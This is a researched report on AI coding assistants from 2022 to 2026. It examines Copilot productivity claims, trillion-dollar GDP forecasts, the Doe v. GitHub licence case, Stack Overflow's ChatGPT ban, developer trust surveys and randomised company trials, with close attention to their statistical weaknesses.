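In December 2022, GitHub launched a business version of Copilot for $19 per user per month, using the slogan "55% faster." The figure came from an exercise in which 70 freelancers finished a simple server. The announcement's opening pitch presented it as a claim about coding in general, without mentioning the exercise or the confidence interval.

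Peng and colleagues noted that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned $464.8 billion in 2021, about 2% of GDP. They wrote that if the result held for all of these workers, the cost savings would be significant and the effect on GDP growth notable. They gave no figure for either, and cautioned that it was unclear who would receive the gains or how jobs would change.

The size of the effect depends mostly on how much of the job the saving covers. If it applied to everything these people do, it would be worth about $259 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. But the group includes statisticians and data scientists, and Houck and colleagues later estimated that even developers spend only about 15% of their day writing new code. If the saving applied to 15% of the wages, it would be worth about $39 billion, less than 0.2% of GDP. Even this smaller gain depends on employers putting the freed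 time to good use, and faster coding may not lead to more finished software.

### Forecasts in the trillions

Several much larger forecasts appeared in 2023, not all based on evidence about programmers. In March, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. Using a database of tasks in more than 900 American occupations, they judged which tasks AI could do. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of the work in the United States and 18% worldwide.

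Hatzius and colleagues based their estimate of the productivity effect partly on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which generally implied that productivity grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster after adoption. They warned that these results were hard to extrapolate to the new tools and that the true boost could be much smaller or larger than their estimate. The forecast therefore offers no independent support for the Copilot figure.

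In June, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimated that 63 uses of the technology could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across the economy if industries adopted them. Software engineering was one of four areas that together made up about three-quarters of that total. McKinsey also estimated that generative AI could raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.6% a year through 2040, depending on how fast companies adopted it and what workers did with the time they saved.

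McKinsey measured programming in a test on its own developers. Over several weeks, each developer did half of the tasks with two AI tools and half with none, and the tasks covered more kinds of work than the toy server. In the article's summary, McKinsey claimed that developers could be "up to twice as fast". That was the best case, writing documentation, where the tools saved 45 to 50% of the time. They saved 35 to 45% on new code, 20 to 30% on restructuring existing code and less than 10% on tasks that the developers considered highly complex.

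Deniz and colleagues also found that developers with the tools completed 54% of the complex tasks in the allotted time, compared with 42% for developers without them. But the participants recorded their own start, finish and break times, and the article gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The forecast most closely tied to Copilot came from *Sea Change in Software Development*, also in June. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, wrote it with Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School and Greg Richards of the consultancy Keystone.AI. They predicted that AI tools for developers could add $1.5 trillion to global GDP by 2030, and reached that figure in four steps:

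1. Copilot users accept about 30% of the suggestions they see.
2. Copilot therefore contributes about 30% of their code and makes them 30% more productive.
3. The world will have 45 million developers in 2030, so the gain is equivalent to 15 million additional "effective developers".
4. Each of these adds nearly $100,000 to GDP, a value taken from a recruitment firm's estimate of what shortages of skilled workers will cost.

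Only the first step comes from measuring Copilot's use, in a sample of 934,533 users. The second step does not follow from it, because a developer who accepts 30 of 100 suggestions may have typed most of the program by hand. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, developers had also left only 46% of accepted suggestions completely unchanged after ten minutes on average, although 76% were still mostly unchanged. Even if Copilot wrote 30% of the code, that would not make developers 30% more productive, because they still have to check that code and do the rest of their job.

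Ziegler and colleagues had already described how easily the acceptance rate can mislead. If Copilot split each suggestion in half and showed the halves one after the other, one acceptance would become two, while the number of rejections would hardly change. A developer who had accepted 30 suggestions and rejected 70 would then accept 60 and reject 70, a rate of 46%. The forecast's method would then give about 21 million effective developers and $2.1 trillion, even though developers would be writing the same amount of code.

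The estimate also took 30% of 45 million to be 15 million. The correct figure is 13.5 million, which lowers the total to about $1.35 trillion. The gain is "as much as" $1.5 trillion in the body of *Sea Change in Software Development*, but "over" $1.5 trillion in the summary at the front. Dohmke and his co-authors said their 30% might be conservative because other studies had found 46% and 55%, the latter in the toy-server experiment, but they added that the precise effect would vary and needed further experiments in real workplaces.

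Dohmke was more cautious that September in the McKinsey interview *Thomas Dohmke on improving engineering experience using generative AI*. He repeated the 55% figure, and an interviewer asked how other companies could ensure the same productivity improvement. Dohmke replied that the figure came from one case study, and that AI did not yet help with other stages of the work, such as pull requests and writing tests. He thought an improvement of 5 to 10% was "still pretty good" for the time being. The method he had used in June gives $225 billion to $450 billion if that range replaces 30%.

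## What developers said about Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and how opinion moved

Programmers first objected to GitHub's use of their code to train Copilot, and then to the wrong answers people posted from ChatGPT. In 2023 they began to argue about what their skills would be worth. Organizations other than GitHub also began large surveys that year. These surveys are a better guide to general opinion than essays by well-known programmers. But their most widely reported finding, a sharp fall in trust in 2025, may be largely due to a change in who answered the question.

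### Copilot's training data and open-source licences

The Free Software Foundation campaigns for software that people are free to run, study, change and share. A month after Copilot's preview began, the foundation called the tool "unacceptable and unjust" in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot* (Robertson, 2021). Its two reasons concerned users' freedom rather than the quality of Copilot's code. One was that Copilot required Microsoft's code editors, which are not entirely free software. The other, which also appears in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Will Fund Papers on Issues Around Microsoft's 'GitHub Copilot'*, was that Copilot is "Service as a Software Substitute", because the model runs on a company's servers, where users can neither inspect nor change it.

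The foundation treated the legal position as unsettled. It offered $500 for each paper it published on the subject, according to jake (2021) on the Linux news site LWN. One question was whether training a model on other people's software counts as fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

Much of the public code on GitHub has a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they keep the author's name and the licence text. Copilot's suggestions normally include neither. In November 2022, developers with code on GitHub filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. The claims, listed in Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, included fraud and interference with a contract. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of them in May 2023.

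The part now on appeal concerns a 1998 copyright law that prohibits removing information about a work's author and licence. Suppose a developer publishes a sorting function with her name and licence in a comment at the top, and Copilot suggests the same function to someone else with two variables renamed and no comment. She may have a case if the law covers near copies, but if it covers only identical ones, nobody has removed anything from her work. *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, gives this "identicality" requirement as the question before the appeal court.

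The companies replied that the developers had alleged only hypothetical injuries (Weld, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 11 February 2026. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, described the judges as sceptical of the developers, while Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported that they questioned how to draw the legal lines. As of 22 July 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World had reported no later news of the case. The appeal is only about missing author and licence information, so even a win for the developers would not establish whether training on public code is lawful.

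Not all opponents of Copilot welcomed the suit. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, shared the developers' anger at GitHub but asked them to pledge not to put financial gain first.

### Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, its moderators temporarily banned answers written with the tool. In a statement that Willison (2022) quoted on 6 December, they explained that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, but "typically look like they might be good" and took almost no effort to produce. They added that people were posting thousands of these answers without being able or willing to check them, and that spotting a bad one often required a careful reading by someone who knew the subject.

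VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reported that Stack Overflow's moderators would punish people for posting ChatGPT's answers "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". A rule that allowed correct answers would have left the volunteers with all the checking. Before ChatGPT, writing a convincing wrong answer took some time and knowledge, which limited how many a site received. If a person can generate an answer in one minute and an expert needs ten minutes to check it, an hour of posting creates ten hours of work for the volunteers.

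The argument is about posting ChatGPT's answers on a public forum, where the poster saves time and strangers have to check the answers. It does not imply that programmers were wrong to use ChatGPT themselves, since they could run the code it gave them and discard it if it failed.

Members of Python's forum considered a similar ban in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. One argued that ChatGPT was unsuitable for answering programming questions because it "has no concept of correctness". A member who worked at OpenAI called a ban entirely reasonable but warned against accusing people of using AI. This member had been shown odd-looking code and thought most of it was probably not from ChatGPT. Another member admitted they had just made a false accusation on Stack Overflow. If a wrong answer from ChatGPT looks like a good human one, moderators will also struggle to tell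 who wrote it.

Later evidence supports the moderators' description of the errors. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 66% of respondents had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", the most common complaint. But the ban did not keep people from taking their questions elsewhere. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 70% of respondents looked for answers by asking AI, and 64% visited the site less for simple questions. The company itself had partnered with OpenAI in May 2024, VentureBeat reported.

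### What programming skills would be worth

Kent Beck, who created the software development method Extreme Programming, put off trying ChatGPT until April 2023. He then tweeted that 90% of his skills had lost all their value, while the leverage of the remaining 10% had grown a thousandfold. He wrote in *90% of My Skills Are Now Worth $0* that he was "extrapolating wildly from a couple of experiences".

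Beck described experiences with writing rather than code. In a group exercise, he had made a sentence punchier, for instance by changing "would like to" to "crave". He realised that ChatGPT could have done this as well as he had, and probably faster. It had also written him a passable rap about software testing. He did not know which of his skills were in the 90%. When people objected that ChatGPT wasn't very good, he replied that it was improving faster than he was.

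In a second essay, *More What, Less How*, Beck argued more specifically that skill in deciding what a program should do would gain value, while skill in working out how to do it would lose value. He compared the change to his father's move in the 1970s from assembly language, in which programmers manage the processor's individual steps, to C, in which a compiler program works out those steps. His father gave up some hard-won skills and went on building the same kind of product. But he could not make the next change, to object-oriented programming, and kept writing C until demand dried up and he retired.

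In June 2025 Beck repeated the claim in an interview that Willison (2025) quoted, and this time he named some of the skills. He said that having a vision, setting milestones and controlling a design's complexity had gained leverage compared with knowing where the punctuation goes in Rust. The 90% and the thousandfold increase are figures of speech. The distinction between "what" and "how" is more useful, but it leaves out checking the code. In Perry and colleagues' folder task, for example, people needed to know how file paths work to notice that the assistant's code was unsafe.

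In a November 2023 *New Yorker* essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, the programmer and writer James Somers worried about the future of the puzzle-solving that employers had always hired him to do. His friend Ben, a much weaker programmer, was building a portrait of King Charles that would flash messages in Morse code, but could not get the device to fetch new messages. Somers had only vague suggestions, while GPT-4 pointed Ben to a feature of the service that stored the messages and supplied code to use it. Ben also had GPT-4 build the game Snake and then change it to show players how far they had strayed from the most efficient route, which Somers was not sure he could have done himself. Somers concluded that GPT-4 alone was a worse programmer than he was "for the moment", but that "Ben plus GPT-4 is a dangerous thing".

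Both projects were small and new, and Ben could see at once whether they worked. They are good evidence that GPT-4 could extend what a hobbyist could build, but weaker evidence about software that a team has to maintain for years. Professional developers were slow to adopt Ben's way of working. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers whether "vibe coding", defined as generating software from prompts, was part of their professional work. About 15% said it was, at least somewhat, and 77% said it was not. Tools then changed quickly, and in the 2026 survey 66% of AI users worked with coding agents.

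Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor who was then running an AI start-up, made a more radical prediction in *The End of Programming* (January 2023). He expected trained AI systems to replace most hand-written programs. By 2026, he had been more accurate about people writing less code than about software no longer consisting of code, because AI was producing a lot of code but the result was usually still an ordinary program. In a Stack Overflow survey, 62% of respondents used JavaScript, 58% used Python, and 52% were still learning new coding skills.

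Sceptics replied that writing code had never been the hard part. In the Slashdot comments on Somers's essay, a user called ranton compared GPT-4 to the first compilers. Ranton did not consider knowing a language's syntax a core programming skill, and did not think non-programmers would succeed with AI, having seen too many of them struggle with simplified development tools. Another commenter repeated an old joke that programmers are safe because clients would have to describe accurately what they want. Beck had similarly written that a description detailed enough to produce exactly the right program amounts to a programming language.

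A commenter called Qbertino, with 37 years of programming experience, thought this was complacent. Qbertino expected that, probably within a year, AI would take less than a minute to turn a client's incoherent requests into a finished solution. This prediction was too early, judging by Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 30% of respondents rated AI tools good or very good at complex tasks and 40% rated them bad or very poor.

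The sceptics were right that writing code is only a small part of the job, but this does not show that AI will be bad at the rest. GPT-4 helped Ben mainly by suggesting a better approach, which is a design skill. Some people who thought that programmers were safe still expected far larger gains than the experiments had found. Ranton, for example, expected AI to make developers ten times as productive.

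In his March 2023 essay *Cheating Is All You Need*, Steve Yegge, a former Amazon and Google engineer, defended AI assistants against the objection that nobody could trust their code. He argued that engineers cannot trust code written by people either, which is why they test and review it. Yegge worked at Sourcegraph, which was developing its own assistant. His argument is sound but limited, because testing and review take time, as Mozannar and colleagues had found, and Stack Overflow's volunteers could not keep up with the reviewing.

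Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, made a different case in March 2023, saying the main benefit for him was that he now attempted projects he would previously have thought too small to justify the time. In a 2024 post, *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2024*, Willison agreed with the writer Gergely Orosz, who had surveyed 211 technology professionals, that the tools had too many advantages to ignore. They made it easier to start projects, move between technologies and work in unfamiliar code. Willison accepted that the tools had drawbacks but thought that people who knew about them could limit the damage. Experiments that give everyone the same task don't measure the benefit he valued most, because they leave out projects that people would otherwise never have started.

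### Why developers used the tools or gave up

Liang, Yang and Myers (2023), in *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, asked a wider group of developers about their reasons. In January 2023 they emailed 10,530 GitHub users who had bookmarked, copied or followed projects connected with Copilot or its rival Tabnine. The 410 who replied, about 4%, had a median of six years' programming experience, and 306 of them used Copilot. ChatGPT was two months old and not on the survey's list, and only 25 people wrote it in.

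Regular users mostly wanted convenience. For 86% of them, autocompletion was an important reason to use the tools, compared with 76% for finishing tasks faster, 68% for not having to look up syntax online, and only half for finding possible solutions. In Barke and colleagues' terms, they valued acceleration more than exploration. Respondents most often said the tools worked best on repetitive code, followed by code with simple logic. To get good results, they most commonly explained clearly what the code should do, and one wrote instructions as if for "a stupid collaborator".

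Among people who did not use the tools regularly, 54% said an important reason was that the code did not meet their requirements, such as running fast enough, 48% that the tools were too hard to control, and 38% that changing or debugging the code took too long. Among users who gave up on a particular piece of code, 43% said the code often did the wrong thing, and 34% said it often failed to meet other requirements.

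Only 5.6% of users in Liang's survey said they often had trouble understanding the code, whereas half of the participants in Vaithilingam and colleagues' experiment had found Copilot's code hard to understand or change. Liang's respondents were describing their own projects, which they knew better than students know a 20-minute exercise, but they could report only the problems they had noticed. To check the code, 74% often looked it over quickly, 64% often examined its logic in depth, and 38% often consulted the documentation.

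The licence dispute had also reached ordinary developers. In the survey, 46% of respondents were concerned that the tools might produce infringing code, and 41% were concerned about the tools' access to their own code. Yet 89% of those who did not use the tools regularly said that avoiding open-source code was not an important reason for this. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample consists largely of enthusiasts. People who rejected Copilot on principle were unlikely to have bookmarked its project page, so the survey probably underestimates how many stayed away for that reason.

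### Stack Overflow's surveys, 2023–2026

The longest series of figures comes from Stack Overflow's annual survey of people who write code. The *2023 Developer Survey* (2023) introduced questions about using AI tools for development. Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reported that 44% of respondents already used these tools and another 26% planned to. The table shows the main results since then.

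| Year | Survey responses | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89,184 | 44% | 77% | 42% |
| 2024 | 65,437 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 49,009 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | 30,903 | new question | 62% | new question |

The 2025 results seemed to show developers turning against tools they were using more than ever. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that trust had not kept pace with use, and repeated two Stack Overflow figures for the share of developers who trusted AI's accuracy, 29% and 33%. The 29% figure was down from 40%. Both 29% and 40% are close to the share who chose "somewhat trust" in each year, so they probably leave out the few who chose "highly trust".

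A bigger problem is that the percentages for different years describe different groups of people. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 60,907 people answered the question about use. About 46,000 of them used AI tools or planned to, and 45,873 people answered the question about favourability. About 37,600 were current users, and 37,302 answered the question about trust. These numbers match so closely that Stack Overflow almost certainly asked only current and planned users about favourability, and only current users about trust. The 2023 trust figures covered both current and planned users, according to TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the other two, including the 16% who did not use AI tools and had no plans to.

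People who have decided against a tool are less likely to think well of it, so including them would lower the percentages even if no user had changed their mind. In 2025, 78.5% of respondents used AI tools, and 32.7% of all respondents trusted the tools' accuracy. If no non-users trusted them, 42% of users did (32.7 ÷ 78.5), almost the same as the 43% in 2024. If a fifth of non-users trusted them, 36% of users did, which is a fall from 2024 but a smaller one than the headlines suggested.

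The same calculation puts favourability at up to 71% among people who used the tools or planned to, against 72% the year before. Ratings on complex tasks also barely changed, after allowing for a new answer option in 2025. The share of respondents who rated the tools good or very good at these tasks fell from 36% to 30%, but 17% chose the new option, which was that they did not use AI for complex tasks or did not know. Without them, the share is again 36%.

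Opinion of AI among people learning to code probably did get worse. The share who viewed it favourably fell from 72% to 53%. Even if every learner with no plans to use AI viewed it unfavourably, the favourable share among the rest was at most 66%, still below 72%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) suggests that students were running into inaccurate or confusing answers. The 2024 trust question already had a neutral option, which 27% of all respondents chose, although Stack Overflow says that the option was new in 2025 and affected the trust figures.

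Stack Overflow changed its trust question in 2026. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% includes 48% who trusted the output when they could easily verify it and 16% who trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Someone who said in 2025 that they somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy could have chosen either of those answers in 2026 without changing their mind.

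Answers to the favourability question changed less. The share with a very favourable view rose from 23% to 32%, while the share with an unfavourable view stayed at about a fifth. This suggests that people who already liked the tools became more enthusiastic. But fewer than half of 2026 respondents answered this question, compared with 68% in 2025.

### Who answers, and why use can grow without trust

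None of these surveys used a random sample of developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Ozar, in *Thoughts About Stack Overflow's Annual Developer Survey*, notes that 76% of respondents in 2024 had an account on the site.

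Now that developers can ask an AI tool instead of visiting Stack Overflow, the site's survey may increasingly miss those who rely most on AI, which would make developers look more sceptical than they are. The number of responses has fallen by about two-thirds since 2023, although that does not show who left. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its archive of answers as data for improving AI systems. GitHub's survey of its own Copilot users may instead overstate developers' enthusiasm, since those people had chosen to try the tool.

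Even in a perfect sample, average trust among users could fall without anyone losing trust. Suppose 44 of 100 developers use an assistant in the first year, and 20 of them trust it. The next year another 35 start using it, perhaps because their employers expect it, and only 7 of them trust it. If the first 44 don't change their minds, the share of users who trust it drops from 45% to 34%. Disappointment could also lower the average. When favourability fell from 77% to 72% in 2024, a Stack Overflow analyst told VentureBeat that more people were probably trying the tools and finding them worse than they had hoped.

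In 2026, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a smaller survey that spring, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 38% of daily users called distrust of the results a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. People who like a tool tend to use it more, and using it may make them like it more, so neither comparison shows whether use or approval came first.

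A developer can also distrust an assistant and still have good reason to use it. Even if it is wrong a third of the time, it saves time when its code takes seconds to check and would take minutes to write by hand. The case for using it is weaker when mistakes do serious harm or are hard to spot. According to Stack Overflow, 67% of developers who used AI in 2026 had it generate code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers depended on.

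## Trials inside companies and the first checks on code quality, 2022–2024

From September 2022, several large companies gave Copilot to a random selection of their developers and counted how much work those with and without it submitted over the following months. These counts were closer to what an employer pays for than the results of a survey or a timed exercise. The developers with Copilot seem to have finished more, though the gain was much smaller than in the toy-server experiment and far from certain. Other researchers then checked whether the extra code was good, mostly on small programs.

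### Three companies and 4,867 developers

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies had designed and run the experiments to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and they gave the economists the data. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft. The experiments used a version of Copilot that was a completion tool based on GPT-3.5, according to InfoQ (2024).

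Microsoft began its trial of Copilot before ChatGPT's release. It chose about half of 1,746 developers at random and emailed them an offer to sign up. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% after two reminders in February 2023. By then, developers in the comparison group had heard about AI assistants and wanted Copilot too, so Microsoft ended the experiment early.

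At Accenture, 320 developers in Southeast Asia took part from July to December 2023. Developers who were offered Copilot also had a training session, and their managers encouraged them to use it, and about 60% did. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers to use Copilot that autumn, in random order. Some teams got it up to six weeks before others, so the comparison lasted at most six weeks.

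The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised it by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

| Company | Developers analysed | Weekly pull requests per developer before the trial | Effect of using Copilot | Standard error (points) | Approximate interval |
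|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 0.86 | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 0.13 | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 0.73 | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% |
| All three | 4,867 | | +26.1% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own. The pooled estimate gives more weight to more precise results, so Microsoft has 64% of the weight with 31% of the developers, while the manufacturer has 6% of the weight with 62% of the developers. The total of almost five thousand developers therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

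Pull requests were also infrequent. Developers completed none in 63% of the weeks observed at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. The estimated gain was about one more pull request per developer every four weeks at Microsoft and every ten months at Accenture.

Accenture had started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues analysed the 204 who remained and estimated that Copilot users completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. They left this trial out of the main result because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%.

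### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

The companies randomly chose who was offered Copilot but could not control who used it. Comparing users with non-users would again skew the results, because keen programmers tend to adopt a tool first. Cui and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the offer and scaled it up to estimate the effect of using Copilot.

Suppose a company offers an assistant to 100 of its 200 developers, chosen at random, and only 50 of them use it. The group of 100 then produces 5% more than the other group. If the offer made no difference to those who ignored it, the 50 users account for the whole increase, so their output rose by 10% on average (5 ÷ 0.5).

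The 5% is the gain a manager can expect from offering the tool and letting people decide whether to use it, and the 10% is the average gain among people who used it because it was offered. Dividing by one half to get the second figure also doubles the uncertainty. If the interval for the offer runs from −1% to 11%, the interval for use runs from −2% to 22%. Both include zero, so the scaling can't make an inconclusive result conclusive.

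In the trials, offering developers Copilot, whether or not they used it, raised pull requests by 3.9% at Microsoft and 9.4% at Accenture during the months before the comparison groups got access. Microsoft's figure is low partly because most of those who signed up did so near the end of that period. The combined effect was 4.7%, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. Scaling up these results to estimate the effect of using Copilot gives a 20% gain. Neither the combined effect nor this estimate is statistically significant.

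The 26% estimate is statistically significant because Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when Copilot use differed most between the two groups, such as those in March 2023 at Microsoft. The weighting is sensible, since weeks when hardly anyone has the tool provide little evidence about its effect. Without it, the pooled estimate is 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1 points. However, nobody had registered an analysis plan before the experiments began, which left the economists more freedom in choosing a method. They acknowledged in an early preview, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, that the estimates were "not very precise" and were significant only with the weighting.

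The result also applies only to developers who would use Copilot if offered it but not otherwise. They may have had the most to gain from it, or they may simply have been more likely to read company emails.

Cui and colleagues also used difference-in-differences and found a gain of only 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. This estimate is more precise, but less trustworthy because developers chose when to start. If both methods measured the same effect, a gain of 6 to 10% would fit both confidence intervals. Houck and colleagues' estimate that faster coding would free 8% of the day falls within that range. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to treat 26% as a possible gain rather than the most likely one.

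### Whether newer developers gained more

Microsoft's data included developers' length of service and seniority. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years. Using Copilot raised output by 27 to 39% for newer employees and 8 to 13% for longer-serving ones, depending on whether output was measured in pull requests, commits or builds (attempts to turn the code into a runnable program). By seniority, the gains were 21 to 40% for junior developers and 7 to 16% for senior ones.

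The estimates suggest that less experienced developers gained more, and the paper's abstract presents this as a finding, but none of these differences in output is statistically significant. Longer-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it. Because the analysis counted anyone who had ever tried the tool as a user, it may understate the benefit to those who kept using it.

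There is firmer evidence that newer employees were keener to try Copilot. By the end of the study, 81.6% of them had adopted it, compared with 72.1% of longer-serving employees.

### GitHub's account of the Accenture trial

In May 2024, GitHub published its own report on a randomised trial at Accenture. Developers with Copilot submitted 8.69% more pull requests, colleagues merged 15% more of what they submitted, and successful builds rose by 84%. GitHub did not give confidence intervals or the number of participants.

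This was almost certainly the trial in the table above. In slides from October 2024, Cui and colleagues reported the same increases, 8.69% in pull requests and 84.17% in successful builds, for 311 Accenture developers who had started in July 2023. GitHub's acknowledgments also name Peng, one of the economists, and several employees whom the economists thanked for help with the data.

In the slides, the effect on pull requests had a standard error of 4.37 points and was just statistically significant. By 2025, the economists had doubled the estimate to 17.94%, but its standard error was now 18.72 points, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. GitHub's figure of 8.69% was therefore much less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

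GitHub also took the 84% increase in successful builds as a sign of higher quality, but the number of successful builds can rise because people build more often. In the economists' later analysis, using Copilot raised the number of builds at Accenture by 92% and lowered the share that succeeded by 17%.

About half of Accenture's builds had succeeded before the trial. If 51 of every 100 builds succeeded at first, these changes would turn those 100 builds into about 192, with 81 successes and 111 failures. That is 59% more successful builds and more than twice as many failed ones.

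A failed build does not mean that the finished software is faulty. Cui and colleagues consider the possibility that developers accepted suggestions and then built the program to test them. Even so, the figures don't support GitHub's claim that quality improved.

Microsoft's results were more encouraging. The share of builds that succeeded hardly changed, and the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose from roughly 60% to 66%. Cui and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of comments, conflicts with other people's changes or the time taken to merge a pull request. These measures depend heavily on what reviewers notice, so they are a limited check on quality.

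### An experiment with Google engineers

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 of their fellow Google employees on a larger exercise than the toy server. The engineers were given ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar C++ code and had to add a service that stored messages on Google's internal systems, update the tests and get all the tests to pass. Half could use three AI features: one that completed code, one that adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that changed code in response to a request in English.

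Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. After adjusting for differences between the participants, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase (p = 0.086).

According to the abstract, AI "significantly shortened" the task. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison between the groups (p = 0.038), but the 21% estimate was not. By chance, 44% of the AI group usually coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and people who coded that much finished faster anyway. This imbalance may explain part of the AI group's advantage in the simple comparison.

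Paradis and colleagues point out that their result is similar to the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found. Their 21% saving in time is equivalent to 27% more output per hour, which is even closer to that gain. But Paradis and colleagues studied a single exercise, while Cui and colleagues studied months of ordinary work, and with intervals this wide, the agreement could be luck.

In the experiment, the estimated gain from AI was larger for senior engineers than for junior ones, but the difference was so uncertain (p = 0.71) that it provides almost no evidence about which group benefits more.

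### GitHub's trial of code quality

None of these trials had independent experts read the code, but an experiment GitHub published in November 2024 did. GitHub recruited developers with at least five years of Python experience to build part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews. Of the 202 who submitted valid code, 104 had used Copilot and 98 had worked without AI.

Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten automated tests. An earlier version of the post, *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* (2024), gave the figure as 56%, with a p-value of 0.04. GitHub later removed an invalid submission and corrected the results. It did not explain why the p-value fell to below 0.01 even though the effect became slightly smaller.

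In the second stage, 25 developers whose own code had passed all the tests reviewed submissions without knowing which came from Copilot users. They found an average of 4.63 "code errors" in programs written with Copilot and 5.35 in the others. Programs in both groups were roughly 85 lines long. GitHub presented this as 13.6% more lines of code per error.

GitHub defined errors as problems that made code harder to understand, such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, and excluded faults that stopped the program from working properly. The groups differed by less than one such error per program. Reviewers also rated the Copilot group's code 2 to 4% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and concision, and were 5% more likely to approve it.

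Dan Cîmpianu, a developer in Romania, criticised the study in Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?*. He argued that the exercise was a routine kind of application that Copilot's training data probably covered well. He also noticed that GitHub reported only 1,293 reviews, although it wrote that at least ten people had reviewed each of the 202 submissions, which would require at least 2,020. Reviewers may have read only some of the submissions, but in that case GitHub should have said how it chose which ones.

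Cîmpianu acknowledged that he was biased against the "AI hype train". His objections are sound, but the test results are still decent evidence that Copilot helped experienced programmers get a small, standard program working. The evidence on style is weaker because each reviewer read about 50 programs on average. A strict reviewer would mark down many of them, so 1,293 reviews provide less information than 1,293 independent opinions. GitHub does not state in its post whether its p-values account for this.

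### Whether other people could maintain the code

Reviewers can only predict how hard a program will be to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested that difficulty directly in a late-2024 experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers had published their plan in advance.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant such as Copilot or Cursor and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who developed them further without AI. If assistants led people to write tangled code, the developers who inherited it should have taken longer or written worse code themselves.

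Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the new participants took or in the quality of their code. They measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a program contains patterns known to make code hard to follow. Borg works at CodeScene, the company that produces the score. Further analysis suggested that any advantage for AI-assisted code was small at most and very uncertain.

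This experiment provides the most reassuring evidence on maintainability from the period, because the researchers observed developers working with the code instead of asking for their opinions. But it covers only one application, one handover and programs written in a single exercise. Borg and colleagues warn that assistants could still cause problems by producing too much code or weakening developers' understanding of their own software. The experiment did not test the effect on understanding, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code.

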